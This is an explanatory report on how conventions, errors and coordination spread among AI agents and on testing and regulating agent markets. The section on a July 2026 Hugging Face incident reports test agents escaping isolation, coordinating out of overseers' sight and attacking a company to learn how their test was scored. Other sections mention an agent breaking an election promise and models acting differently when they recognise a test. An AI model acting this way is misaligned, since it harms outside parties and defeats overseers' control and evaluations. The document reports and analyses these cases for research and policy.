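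Data from outages could show which view is closer to the truth. If switching works, the number of completed requests across all providers should barely fall when one of them fails. Hourly sales at firms that use the failed provider should also stay close to those at similar firms that don't. Researchers would need providers' request logs and spare capacity figures, and sales records from their customers. They would also need to know each provider's suppliers, since a firm with contracts for three models may still depend on one cloud. Financial firms in the European Union already have to keep registers of their technology suppliers, including important subcontractors. Similar records for shops and other firms would show how many of their backups rely on the same company.

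## How conventions, information and faults spread among agents

The failures in the last section spread through contracts, from a supplier to the firms that depended on it. Agents can also pass words, habits and errors to any agent they exchange messages with. How far something spreads this way depends on which agents are in contact, how readily an agent adopts it, and whether one contact is enough for adoption.

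### The reproduction number

Imagine that a shop's agent wrongly tells other agents that a certain coat is waterproof, and that some of them repeat the claim. Epidemiologists describe this kind of spread with the *reproduction number*, R, which is the average number of new adopters that each adopter creates while hardly anyone else has adopted:

R = contacts per day × chance of adoption per contact × days spent passing it on

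If each agent messages 20 others a day, has a 10% chance of convincing each one, and repeats the claim for one day, R is 20 × 0.1 × 1 = 2. One agent convinces two, those two convince four, and on the tenth day more than 1,000 agents adopt the claim. Growth slows once many messages go to agents that have already adopted it. In a *well-mixed* population, where every agent is equally likely to contact every other, the share z that the claim eventually reaches satisfies:

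z = 1 − e^(−Rz)

When R is 2, z is about 80%. The agents in that 80% each send two convincing messages on average, or 1.6 per agent in the whole population. The messages land at random, so about 20% of agents receive none.

| Contacts per day | R | Eventual reach among a million agents |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.5 | 2 agents on average |
| 9 | 0.9 | 10 agents on average |
| 15 | 1.5 | 58% of agents, unless the claim dies out early |
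| 20 | 2 | 80% of agents, unless the claim dies out early |
| 30 | 3 | 94% of agents, unless the claim dies out early |

When R is below 1, the average total is 1/(1 − R), the same formula as the feedback multiplier for falling prices. Halving the contacts from 20 to 10 lowers R from 2 to 1, and the claim stops growing. Even when R is 2, a claim that starts with one agent dies out early by chance about 18% of the time, mostly because none of the first 20 messages succeeds.

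The number of contacts, like market depth in a sell-off, is a property of the market rather than of any single agent, so the same agent may be harmless in one market and spread errors widely in another. The formula also applies to harmful content that leads agents to copy it to others. A limit on messages can contain such content even if no agent becomes better at resisting it.

### When one contact is not enough

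An agent adopts some changes only after more than one of its contacts has adopted them. For example, a shop's agent gains little by switching to a new format for product descriptions until several of its trading partners use it. The sociologists Damon Centola and Michael Macy named this *complex contagion* in 2007. It resembles Granovetter's threshold model, except that an agent responds only to its own contacts.

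The shape of the network then has a very different effect. Suppose a million agents have four contacts each, and two agents that are in contact with each other adopt the new format first. In one network, the agents form a ring, and each deals with the two nearest agents on each side. In the other, each deals with four agents from anywhere in the population.

| | Ring of near neighbours | Random contacts |
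|---|---|---|
| One adopting contact is enough | Reaches everyone, but adds only four agents per round | Reaches everyone in fewer than 20 rounds |
| Two adopting contacts are necessary | Reaches everyone, adding two agents per round | Almost always stops at the first two agents |

In the ring, the agent next to the first two deals with both of them, so it adopts. The next agent then has two adopting contacts as well. With random contacts, hardly any agent deals with both of the first two. Clusters of agents that mostly deal with one another therefore slow a rumour, because many messages go to agents that already know it, but they help spread a practice that needs reinforcement from more than one contact.

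Hubs, which are agents with far more contacts than most, can make a rumour spread much faster. If 95% of agents have five contacts a day and 5% have 105, the average is ten, and the formula above gives an R of 1. But more than half of all contacts reach a hub, so new adopters have 57.5 contacts a day on average, and R is actually 5.75. This assumes that hubs receive as many messages as they send. If they broadcast to many agents but hear no more than anyone else, R stays at 1.

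Hubs may hold back a complex contagion. If agents switch once a quarter of their contacts have, an ordinary agent in this example needs two adopting contacts and a hub needs 27. The hub is hard to convert, though it can convert many others afterwards. If every agent instead needs only two adopting contacts, a hub will probably be among the first to switch.

### How LLM agents settle on a name

Conventions spread in a similar way. In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024) had LLM agents play the naming game, a standard model of how groups come to share a word. In each step, two randomly paired agents each chose a name from the same list of ten letters. Both gained 100 points if the names matched and lost 50 if they didn't. Each agent remembered only its last five games and was not told that it belonged to a larger group.

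Every group of 24 agents ended up using a single name. This took about 15 rounds with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and two versions of Llama 3, and longer with Llama 2. Groups of up to 200 agents also reached agreement at a similar speed. The agents converged because they nearly always repeated a name after it matched their partner's, and nearly always switched to their partner's name after a mismatch.

Which name wins is harder to predict. When the list contained the whole alphabet, groups always chose A, which was predictable because single agents strongly preferred A from the start. But groups also favoured one name over another when single agents showed no significant preference between them. With a choice of only Q or M, Llama 3.1 agents chose M 50.8% of the time when they had no memory, which is consistent with chance, and 56.3% of the time by their third game.

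The preference for M came from how the agents responded to their past games. An agent that had played M, then Q, and failed to match either time chose M next in 84.8% of cases. An agent that had played Q, then M, and also failed both times chose Q in only 45.1%. Successful games with M then made M even more common.

Ashery and colleagues conclude that developers must also test groups, because this collective bias is not easy to deduce from isolated agents. Their data suggest that a developer could start with a simpler test, giving a single agent each possible short history and recording its choice. A similar test predicted how far posts spread among LLM agents. The developer would still need a simulation to learn how strongly the group amplifies any bias.

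### How few agents can overturn a convention

Once every agent used the same name, the researchers added committed agents that always used the other one. Theoretical models put the share of committed agents needed to switch the group to the other name at between 10% and 40%, and an earlier experiment with people found about 25%. Among LLM agents, it ranged from 2% (1 agent in a group of 48) to 67% (16 in a group of 24), depending on the model and on which name the group already used.

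Groups gave up their less favoured name much more easily than their favoured one. Llama 3.1 groups abandoned the less favoured name even without committed agents. The percentage of committed agents needed to change a name in one model is therefore a poor guide to the percentage needed in another. Each group in the experiment contained copies of one model, and every agent could meet every other. The percentages would probably differ in a market where agents run on several models, and in a network with clusters, a small committed group might win over only its own cluster.

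The same process could determine which product format or payment protocol trading agents use. If a large shop's agents always insisted on one format, they would be a committed minority. But real formats differ in cost and quality, whereas Q had no advantage over M in the naming game.

### Posts and attention on Moltbook

Moltbook, a forum where AI agents post, comment and vote and people are only supposed to watch, opened on 28 January 2026. *Form Without Function* (2026) cites a Reuters report of 10 March that Meta had acquired it. On its homepage, reproduced in *OpenClaw AI Agents as Informal Learners at Moltbook* (2026), Moltbook claimed more than 2.8 million agents and 1.5 million posts, or about one post for every two agents.

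Price, AlMuhanna and colleagues (2026), in *Let There Be Claws*, examined the first 12 days and found only 15,083 accounts that had posted or commented. They measured inequality with the *Gini coefficient*, which is 0 if every account has the same amount and close to 1 if one account has nearly everything. It was 0.601 for posts and 0.992 for upvotes. It would also be 0.992 if 0.8% of accounts shared all the upvotes equally and the rest had none. *The Rise of AI Agent Communities* (2026) cites another count, in which the top 10% of posts received 96.64% of upvotes.

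When one account commented on another's posts, the second commented back only about 1% of the time, and the accounts that received the most comments were largely different from those that wrote the most. This pattern is closer to the broadcasting hubs in the earlier example than to hubs that take in as much information as they send out. Most accounts were also active only briefly, with a median of two and a half minutes between their first and last recorded actions.

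The inequality in upvotes is too large for gaps in the data to explain, but the 1% figure is less certain because Price and colleagues could see at most 100 comments per post and no replies to comments, where many conversations would take place. In a later 15-day period, *Frame Entrepreneurs in an AI Agent Community* (2026) counted 6,384 posts by a single account, about one every three and a half minutes. A few very active programs can evidently produce much of what looks like the behaviour of a population.

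### How much people steered

People could also make their agents post. *The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026) reports that a security failure exposed the forum's database, which showed that about 17,000 human accounts controlled 1.5 million agents, an average of 88 each. The failure also let people post as any agent.

Li tried to separate autonomous posts from prompted ones by their timing. Most agents on Moltbook use software that wakes them at regular intervals, typically every four hours or more, to read the forum and decide whether to post. Li therefore calculated:

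Coefficient of variation = standard deviation of the gaps between posts / average gap

An agent that posts exactly every four hours scores 0. Among 9,838 accounts with at least five posts, 15.3% scored below 0.5, which Li classifies as autonomous. Another 54.8% scored above 1, which Li takes as a sign of human influence, and the remaining 29.9% were unclear.

The autonomous share is probably an underestimate. If an agent wakes every four hours and has a one-in-four chance of posting each time, its score is √(1 − 0.25), or 0.87, even though no human intervened. It would have to post more than three quarters of the time to count as autonomous. An agent running on a laptop that sleeps at night would also look irregular.

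Li's best support for the timing test comes from a 44-hour shutdown, after which owners had to log their agents in again. Irregular accounts made up 87.7% of those that posted in the first six hours. Li compares this with an overall share of 36.9%, although that share is given elsewhere as 54.8%. The 87.7% is well above both figures. Neither the wording of posts nor the profiles of agents' owners was significantly associated with timing.

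Some evidence of manipulation does not depend on this test. Four accounts wrote 32% of all comments, often within a second of one another, and their share fell to 0.5% after the forum intervened. Li also traced six widely noticed episodes, including the founding of a religion about crustaceans and manifestos against humanity. None began with a clearly autonomous account. Four began with accounts that showed signs of human involvement, the forum's design encouraged one, and the evidence on the last was mixed.

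### Influence, or posting side by side

Even when agents did post by themselves, they may not have affected one another. Li, Li and Zhou (2026) tested this in two ways in *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* In the first test, they divided each agent's posts into successive sets, for example of ten, and checked whether each set resembled the most popular posts in the previous set more than the least popular ones. It did not, and the results looked the same when the researchers shuffled the scores at random.

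They then compared an agent's posts before and after it commented on someone else's post. Its later posts were no closer in meaning or wording to the one it had commented on, and the results largely overlapped with those for random posts from the same day. The most influential accounts changed from day to day, so no lasting leaders emerged.

Feng, Huang and colleagues (2026) reached nearly the opposite conclusion in *MoltNet*, using a month of activity by 148,000 agents. They report that agents responded strongly to social rewards, converged on each community's norms and enforced those norms on others.

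The studies may disagree partly because they count different things as influence. The tests by Li and colleagues would not detect a change in an agent that posted more often after receiving upvotes but kept to the same subjects and words. Those tests also cover only agents with long posting histories, and the most active agents changed least, so newer or less active agents might be easier to influence.

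If Li and colleagues are right, the single-agent aggregate model works fairly well for the content of Moltbook. The average subject of a day's posts hardly changed after the first few days, and someone who knew each agent's instructions could have predicted much of what the forum would contain. They couldn't have predicted the distribution of upvotes from those instructions, because an agent's instructions don't determine how much attention it receives.

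### Six agents and a shortage of energy

Agents on Moltbook did not have to depend on one another. In August experiments reported in *AI Agent Economics*, Zhang and Shang (2026) made agents interdependent to test whether they would develop economic relations without being told to. Each simulated world contained six identical agents and ran for up to 25 days. An agent started with 38 units of energy, used 3 units a day plus 0.08 each time it called its language model, and dropped out when it had none left. Each day there were three cybersecurity tasks, worth 14, 22 and 34 units to agents that solved them.

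In the 12 main worlds, which used GPT or DeepSeek models, the agents elected a leader. The leader assigned the tasks in half of these worlds and had no such power in the other half. Across the 12 worlds, agents made 86 gifts or loans of energy. Of the 34 that went to an agent with too little energy to meet the next day's charge, 32 gave it enough. The table shows averages per world. It also covers 12 further worlds in which Zhang and Shang changed one feature of the version where the leader assigned the tasks.

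| World | Transfers | Transfers that kept an agent going | Loans | Promises of tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leader assigns tasks | 8.7 | 2.7 | 2.2 | 1.7 |
| Leader has no power | 5.7 | 2.2 | 0.8 | 0 |
| No instruction to survive | 11.5 | 3.5 | 0.3 | 1.5 |
| Neutral words for political terms | 11.8 | 4.0 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Running out of energy has no effect | 0.3 | 0 | 0 | 9.0 |

Changing the words made much less difference than changing the consequences. When agents no longer needed energy to continue, they almost stopped giving it away, but they still competed for tasks and promised them to one another in return for support. In one world, an agent won an election after promising another agent a task for its support, then gave the tasks to others and later admitted breaking its promise.

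Giving the leader power also increased inequality, by 0.085 on an index based on the Gini coefficients of tasks and energy. The p-value was 0.025, exactly the significance threshold the researchers had set in advance. Most of the increase came from energy, since inequality in task assignments rose by only 0.02.

Zhang and Shang provided much of this economy themselves, including the tasks, the shortage, the elections, the private messages and a tool for transferring energy. They acknowledge that minimal conditions do not mean a world without mechanisms. They left open how agents would use them. Language models have also read many descriptions of loans and election promises, so the experiment shows that agents will apply such ideas without being prompted to, but not that they would invent them.

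The comparison with a world without tasks is weaker. Agents there made no transfers, which Zhang and Shang take as evidence that exchange needs production. But they ran only one such world, and all six agents dropped out because they had used up a separate quota of model calls, even though they still had energy. A gift of energy could not have saved any of them, so the agents may have made no transfers because none were needed.

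The two model families also behaved differently. When energy lost its effect, transfers fell from 41 to 1 across four matched pairs of worlds. At least 39 of the 41 occurred in two GPT worlds, while the whole increase in promises came from DeepSeek worlds. These economies were unproductive. Agents in the 12 main worlds earned 944 units from tasks but spent about 1,470 on model use. They lasted about 11 days on average, whereas an agent that did nothing would have lasted at least 12. As with the contracts in Diagon, deciding and negotiating could cost more than the work was worth.

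### The message board in the Hugging Face incident

Agents coordinated far more in a July 2026 incident than on Moltbook, although nobody had planned for them to meet. OpenAI was running tens of thousands of agents on a test of cybersecurity skills. OpenAI says it intends agents to remain isolated from one another in most of its training and testing, but about 1,200 of these agents found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week. About 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, even though this was outside their assigned tasks.

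These figures come from METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR, which evaluates AI systems, and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI examining the messages and about 1,300 records of agents' actions and reasoning. They concluded that the attack was mainly an attempt to learn how the test was scored.

Within a few hours of the first message on the shared message board, more than 50 agents had joined and sent over 1,000 messages. This growth should not be used to calculate a reproduction number, because OpenAI launched further batches of agents on 10 and 11 July, and some of the increase came from these new arrivals rather than from agents recruiting others.

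A hierarchy also developed. Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) recounts that the agent that had created the board was running short of computing time and handed its work to a newer agent, which began to assign jobs. This second agent sent about 10% of all assignments while it was active, and recipients often passed parts of their work to others. In a random sample of 30 agents, nine had received work traceable to it. The agents also developed common signals for claiming, pausing, vetoing and stopping work. These signals are conventions like those in the naming game, but they have a practical use. The agents divided the work by assignment instead of price, so the group resembled one of Coase's firms more than a market.

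Many agents on the board faced the same problem, because OpenAI had unintentionally given them impossible tasks. One agent's discovery could help all the others, so they had a reason to pay attention to one another that agents on Moltbook mostly lacked. Some ran experiments that risked their own results to gain information for the group. According to METR, the agents reached milestones together that they could not have reached alone.

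That is strong evidence that interaction mattered, but similarity among the agents probably contributed too. OpenAI attributes the activity mainly to one research model, and copies of a model that face the same obstacle may try the same thing without any contact. METR's account also has gaps, because the dataset did not include every message and the investigators relied on often unreliable AI agents to analyse records too long for people to read in full. To find out how much the message board added, researchers would have to run the same agents on the same tasks without any means of communication and compare their behaviour.

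## Testing and regulating a market of agents as a whole

Running the same agents with and without contact would show how much the message board mattered in the Hugging Face incident. Whole-market tests are based on the same comparison. Researchers put many agents in a simulated market, let them react to one another and change one feature at a time. Central banks have begun to build such tests for AI traders. The results could help regulators choose safeguards, because a rule that restrains a single agent may have little effect on many interacting agents.

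### How to build a whole-market test

The Bank for International Settlements (BIS) and its two partner central banks launched Project Logos, the simulated financial market mentioned earlier, on 4 June 2026. According to BIS's *Project Logos* (2026), LLM agents will act as portfolio managers, deciding how much of a fund to hold in each asset. The researchers will compare them with managers that follow fixed rules, look for the causes of correlated decisions, test whether stress amplifies them and try out interventions. BIS plans to produce a proof of concept and a report. In June it listed the project as ongoing and gave no results.

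A test of this kind requires five main choices, illustrated here with an invented example.

| Choice | Example |
|---|---|
| Agent population | 60 fund managers, with 20 running on each of three language models |
| Market rules | Two shares and cash, one round of trading a day, prices that move with net orders |
| Information | Past prices, a daily news summary and the manager's own holdings |
| Shock | News on day 30 that lowers one share's price by 5% |
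| Rule-based comparison | 60 managers that sell by formula when volatility rises |

The rule-based comparison helps identify the cause of a crash. Suppose the share falls by 12% with LLM managers. If it falls by 11% with the formula, the problem lies in the shock or the market rules, and replacing the language models would barely help. If it falls by only 6% with the formula, the LLM managers' decisions are worth examining.

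A second comparison separates feedback among the managers from their similar responses to the same initial fall. In the control run, the managers see the 5% fall but not the effects of their own orders, and a program calculates how far those orders would have moved the price. With the feedback value of 0.4 used earlier for automated selling, the total fall would be 7% in the control run and 8.3% in the live run, where managers see every later price. The extra 1.3 points would come from managers reacting to one another's sales.

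Researchers also need many runs with different *seeds*, the numbers that start a simulation's random draws. If none of n runs produces a crash, the true crash rate could still be as high as 1 − 0.05^(1/n), at the 95% confidence level.

| Runs without a crash | Highest plausible crash rate |
|---|---|
| 3 | 63% |
| 5 | 45% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |

Several of the LLM experiments described earlier used three to five runs per condition, which is enough to detect a large effect on the average price but provides almost no information about rare disasters.

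The last step is to compare the simulation with real data. In real markets, for example, turbulent days cluster together and very large price moves are more common than they would be under a bell curve. A simulation that lacks these features is probably wrong, but matching them doesn't prove it right, because very different models can produce the same pattern. Central banks have some experience with this problem, and *Agent based modeling at central banks* reviews their simulations of households and financial institutions. Breeden also describes stress exercises with several rounds, in which financial firms learn what others have done and respond again. A regulator could ask firms to enter their actual trading agents in such an exercise, so that it wouldn't have to guess how firms will instruct them.

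### How far to trust the simulations

Researchers use LLM agents to represent either people or other LLM agents. When the agents represent people, for instance to predict how savers would react to a rumour, the prediction is only as accurate as their resemblance to people. In the price-forecasting experiments, LLM agents followed trends as people do but varied less in their strategies. In Logos, LLM agents represent other LLM agents, so they need to resemble the agents that firms will deploy, including their instructions, tools and data, but don't need to resemble people.

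Small differences in instructions can matter a great deal. HedgeNordic (2026), a trade site, describes a test in which a language model chose between the S&P 500 and another asset. Even when the prompt gave the other asset the better story and a much better Sharpe ratio, a measure of return for the risk taken, the model chose the S&P 500 a quarter of the time. Similar prompts could also lead to quite different recommendations. A shared preference for the famous asset won't average out across managers, and a test that uses only one prompt may give an untypical result however often researchers repeat it. The uncertainty in the estimated average is:

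Standard error = √[w²/P + c²/(P × S)]

Here w is the variation caused by wording, c is the variation caused by chance, P is the number of prompts and S is the number of runs per prompt. Suppose wording changes the size of a crash by about 3 percentage points and chance by about 5. With 100 runs in total, the standard error is 3.0 points if they all use one prompt and 0.8 points if they are split evenly across 20 prompts.

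A new model can make a test result obsolete. Claude 3.7 handled the swapped signal colours that Claude 3.5 had got wrong every time. Results can also depend on the type of agent. ECB economists conclude from the mutual fund experiment that financial stability may depend as much on the architecture of AI systems as on economic conditions. A test with only LLM agents could therefore mislead a regulator overseeing a market of mostly Q-learning agents.

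Simulations usually supply every agent with correct figures, which real agents have to find. For *Large Language Models and Stock Investing*, a working paper from Spain's securities regulator, Crisóstomo and Mykhalyuk (2026) asked ChatGPT, Gemini, DeepSeek and Perplexity for stock market predictions. The models' recommendations suffered from outdated or invented information and from errors carried from one step to the next, although the models could beat the market with guidance and supervision. A simulation that leaves out such errors may make the market look safer than it is. Replaying real history has a different weakness, because a model trained on accounts of the 2008 crash can use them to predict what happens next. An invented crisis avoids this problem but provides no real outcome to compare with the simulation.

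Models may also behave differently because they recognise a test, and Breeden cites evidence from the UK's AI Security Institute that some do. A trading agent might therefore take fewer risks in a test than it would with a client's money. If firms shared their records, researchers could check for this by comparing the agent's simulated orders with its real ones in similar conditions.

Some conclusions hold despite these doubts. Shared errors don't average out, whatever the model, and firms with the capacity to read only 500 applications can't keep up with 8,000. A simulated bubble among mixed models also shows that testing each model only with copies of itself can miss a danger, though it doesn't show how common such bubbles would be. The finding that LLM sellers charge high prices when they see each other's full price history deserves some confidence too, since two research groups found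 it. Precise numbers deserve much less confidence. For instance, the share of committed agents needed to overturn a convention varied enormously between models.

### Halts and limits on joint selling

Breeden raised the possibility of guardrails that would limit or stop trading across a whole market if faulty AI models caused a meltdown. A *circuit breaker* pauses trading when prices move too far, while a *kill switch* usually disconnects particular programs. Either can interrupt a feedback loop, but a pause has a lasting benefit only if it gives buyers time to enter the market.

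Past trading halts have had mixed results. During the 2010 flash crash, an American futures exchange paused trading in the main contract for five seconds, and prices began to recover after it resumed. In January 2016, China introduced a circuit breaker that closed its stock markets for the day after a 7% fall. It closed them twice in four trading days, and the authorities then suspended it. One common explanation is that investors rushed to sell before the halt could trap them. AI agents that know the rules might do the same faster than human investors.

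A kill switch can make matters worse if the agents are also buying. Suppose investors want to sell $100 million of shares and buy $80 million, so net selling is $20 million. AI agents account for $60 million of the sales.

| Purchases by AI agents | Net selling with the agents | Net selling without them |
|---|---|---|
| $50 million | $20 million | $10 million |
| $70 million | $20 million | $30 million |

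A regulator would need to know what the agents are doing as a group before switching them off. Limiting their combined share of trading is less drastic, and in Kohli's simulations it reduced the tail loss by about a third. Its main drawback is that some clients have to wait to trade while prices fall.

Bank deposits raise a similar problem. *MAS flags risks of using AI agents in digital-asset trading* (Tan, 2026) reports that Chia Der Jiun, who heads the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), warned on 9 October that agents could move money "for smaller differences in benefits and incentives". A saver with $20,000 may not change banks to earn $60 more a year, but an agent could do it for her in seconds. According to the news site El Balad, Chia told the Singapore FinTech Festival that financial institutions may need to limit agents' transactions to control the risk of running short of cash.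 Such a limit slows withdrawals but can also encourage them. If a bank lets agents withdraw only 5% of its deposits a day, an agent that expects others to withdraw has a reason to withdraw before they do.

### Identity, liability and deposits

Halting a faulty agent or recovering money from its owner requires knowing whose agent it is. The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS) plans a common protocol called "Know Your Agent", which would let banks and payment companies check an agent's identity, its authority and the tasks its principal has given it. Hong Kong's banking regulator has started Project SAGE to address the governance and security of agents that make financial transactions, according to FinanceAsia's *Know your agent* (2026). These projects are too new to provide evidence of their effects on a market.

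Stock exchanges offer a precedent. Since 2018, European Union law has required trading venues to be able to identify which orders come from algorithms, which algorithm produced each order and who is responsible for it. Such records could also help distinguish feedback from a common response to news.

But knowing an agent's identity doesn't show which other agents resemble it. A register could list 10,000 agents with 10,000 different principals without showing that they all run on one model. To reveal shared errors, it would need to include the model, its version and the supplier of the risk rules. Identification also has drawbacks because it exposes more about what people buy, makes agents easier to block and can split trade into separate groups, as it did in the Diagon market.

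Liability gives firms a reason to prevent harm, but it is hard to apportion when many agents cause the harm together. Suppose 100 firms run trading agents whose combined selling costs other investors $100 million a year. Spreading out its agents' sales would cost one firm $200,000 and reduce those losses by $1 million.

| What the firm has to pay | Saving in damages if it spreads its sales | Worth doing for the firm? |
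|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $0 | No |
| An equal share of the total harm | $10,000 | No |
| The harm that its own selling adds | $1 million | Yes |

Courts have sometimes divided damages by market share when they could not tell which company had caused an injury, as California's Supreme Court did in 1980 in a case about the drug DES. This compensates the victims, but the table shows that it may do little to change what each firm does. Charging each firm for the harm it adds would work better, but that means estimating what would have happened without the firm's agents, which requires a simulation good enough to persuade a court.

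A *deposit* avoids some of this difficulty because the agent's principal pays in advance and loses the money if the agent cheats. It deters cheating if:

Deposit × chance of detection > gain from cheating

If a fake shop takes $120 for a coat and has an 80% chance of being caught, it must stand to lose a deposit of more than $150 for the fraud to be unprofitable. A seller can escape a bad reputation by taking a new identity, but it still loses the deposit. Deposits work poorly when buyers can't judge what they bought. Deterring a garage that saves $4 by doing the wrong repair, with only a 5% chance of detection, would take a deposit of more than $80. Deposits also tie up honest sellers' money. At $150 an order, a shop with 1,000 open orders would have $150,000 on deposit, which a large retailer could afford more easily than a new one.

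Reputation costs less, but the repair-market experiment gave it only mixed support.

### Market rules that improve joint work

Market rules can also help agents cooperate. In Economy of Minds, a system from Harvard's Kempner Institute, agents bid virtual money for the chance to carry out the next step of a task, and no person or central program assigns the roles. According to the institute's own account, *Building an Economy of AI Minds* (John, 2026), agents earn money when their actions help complete the task. Those that repeatedly take unhelpful actions lose money and may have to leave.

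The researchers tested groups of 10 to 17 agents on mathematics, finance, scientific research, chip design and the coordination of computing systems. On a set of mathematics problems, a group built on the Llama 3.1 model raised its accuracy from 15.9% to 57% after a series of practice problems. A single agent built on the same model scored 51.9%, so the trained group did better by about five percentage points.

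Removing parts of the market design, such as the auction, generally lowered performance, which suggests that the improvement came partly from the rules and not only from the extra agents. The researchers still plan to compare the group with a stronger model and with a single agent given the same total computing, so we don't yet know whether the market is the best use of that computing.

The agents in Economy of Minds also worked on the same task, and the system rewarded them according to whether they helped. Commercial agents serve principals with opposed interests and, like the agents in Diagon, may have trouble judging the work they pay for. An auction can direct work to the most suitable agent only if bids and rewards reflect what each agent contributes.

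Auctions can also reduce the advantage of speed, much as collecting offers for a minute would in a shopping market. In 2015 the economists Eric Budish, Peter Cramton and John Shim proposed that financial exchanges replace continuous trading with frequent auctions, each of which would execute all the orders from a short, fixed interval together at one price. Traders would have to wait briefly for their orders to execute, and the price would still fall if every agent wanted to sell in the same auction.

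### Trials with real money

A *regulatory sandbox* lets firms try new products with a limited number of customers under a regulator's supervision. A sandbox for agents could be a partly sealed market with real buyers and sellers and a cap on spending. MAS has helped publish safeguards for financial agents, called SAFR, and Tan reports that it has released software firms can use to experiment with them. MAS also intends to test agents that monitor cash needs and make payments.

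A trial in which agents hold a small share of the market can miss a problem that becomes serious at a larger share. In the portfolio-insurance example, agents that hold 1% of a market have a feedback value of 0.04, which enlarges a 5% fall to 5.2%. If the same agents held 20%, the feedback value would be 0.8 and the total fall 25%. A successful trial at 1% would therefore be weak evidence that a launch at 20% is safe. A better trial would use a small market in which agents hold 20%, although its participants would risk larger losses.

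### Official positions in 2026

In her June speech, Breeden said regulators must ask whether the financial system can observe and contain what AI models do, as well as whether each firm uses them well. She also asked whether agents' objectives could include public policy goals. The honest sellers in the repair-market experiment suggest this could work, but they lost money. For payments, she left open how people should consent to a series of transactions and who should pay for mistaken ones. She considers it unrealistic to have a person check every action.

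The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates the work of national financial regulators, has put more weight on human supervision. Its *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), a consultation report published on 10 June, proposed 12 practices for individual financial institutions, covering areas such as responsibility, data, testing, cyber risk and dependence on outside suppliers. The FSB presented the practices as options to choose from and said they were not an international standard.

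The final version followed on 15 October and still had 12 practices. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *FinTech Global FS Regulatory Round-up* (2026) describes it as a toolkit that firms can adapt and that the FSB will update. The main changes concerned agents. According to CNA's *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI*, the FSB now says more intensive human oversight is critical for higher-risk uses. It also wants firms to define clearly when an agent must ask for approval.

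Such triggers are useful for a single agent but can fail when many agents act at once. If an agent must ask before selling more than $10,000 of shares, a million agents could each sell $9,000, or $9 billion in total, without asking. If a crash sets off 10,000 requests at once, 50 employees who spend two minutes on each will need almost seven hours. The FSB's triggers would need to depend partly on what other agents are doing, which a single firm usually can't see.

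Some existing rules cover more than one system at a time, mostly by regulating what many firms share. California's law on pricing algorithms applies when competitors use the same one. In Britain, the Critical Third Parties regime allows regulators to supervise technology suppliers that the financial system depends on. CNA's *Bank of England says it is testing AI risks to financial system* reported in April that the government expected to choose the first suppliers during 2026. Members of Parliament complained that the powers were unused. The regime could make a shared supplier more reliable, but it would not stop agents that run on different suppliers' models from selling at the same time.

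### The case for waiting

One objection to new rules is that the market is too young, and that rules written now might suit today's agents but obstruct better ones. A Mercer survey of 131 asset managers, reported in InvestmentNews' *Most asset managers are using AI* (2026), found that 55% had built AI into at least one investment process, but that AI barely affected portfolio construction or trade execution. The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee said in April that firms had not yet deployed agents in ways that threatened the whole financial system.

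Regulation might also protect large companies from competition. If compliance costs a provider $500,000 a year, that is five cents per user for a company with ten million users and $50 per user for one with 10,000. An identity scheme run by established firms could keep new ones out altogether.

The FSB's experience shows how quickly guidance can become outdated. Its June draft advised financial institutions to treat AI as "synthetic employees". By October, the FSB had removed this advice and warned that agents don't reason like humans (PYMNTS, *FSB Says Banks Need to Have Company-Wide AI Regulation*, 2026). The FSB could drop the comparison easily because the guidance was voluntary, whereas a law based on it would have been harder to change.

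But waiting also has risks. Computer Weekly's *Bank of England explores trading ‘kill switches’ to contain AI meltdowns* reports that in January a committee of British MPs said the "wait-and-see approach" of the Bank and another regulator exposed the public to serious potential harm. The Bank rejected that description and pointed to its simulations, though its policy committee also warned that the risk could rise rapidly as adoption grew. A market can also become closed without public rules. Large companies are already choosing payment protocols and terms of access, and a standard that everyone uses is hard to replace, no matter who chose it.

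The objection is therefore strong against expensive licences and rules tied to one technology, but weaker against record-keeping, shared tests and emergency halts, which a regulator can revise as agents change. At the Singapore conference where Chia spoke in October, Norberto de Andrade, an AI policy adviser, argued for rules that address a technology's effects, whatever its type.

A regulator could also spare small providers by applying stricter duties only once agents with similar risk rules hold, say, 5% of a market. At that share, the agents in the portfolio-insurance example would enlarge a shock by a quarter. But the regulator could not tell when the agents had reached 5% unless firms were already recording which agents traded, for whom and under which rules.
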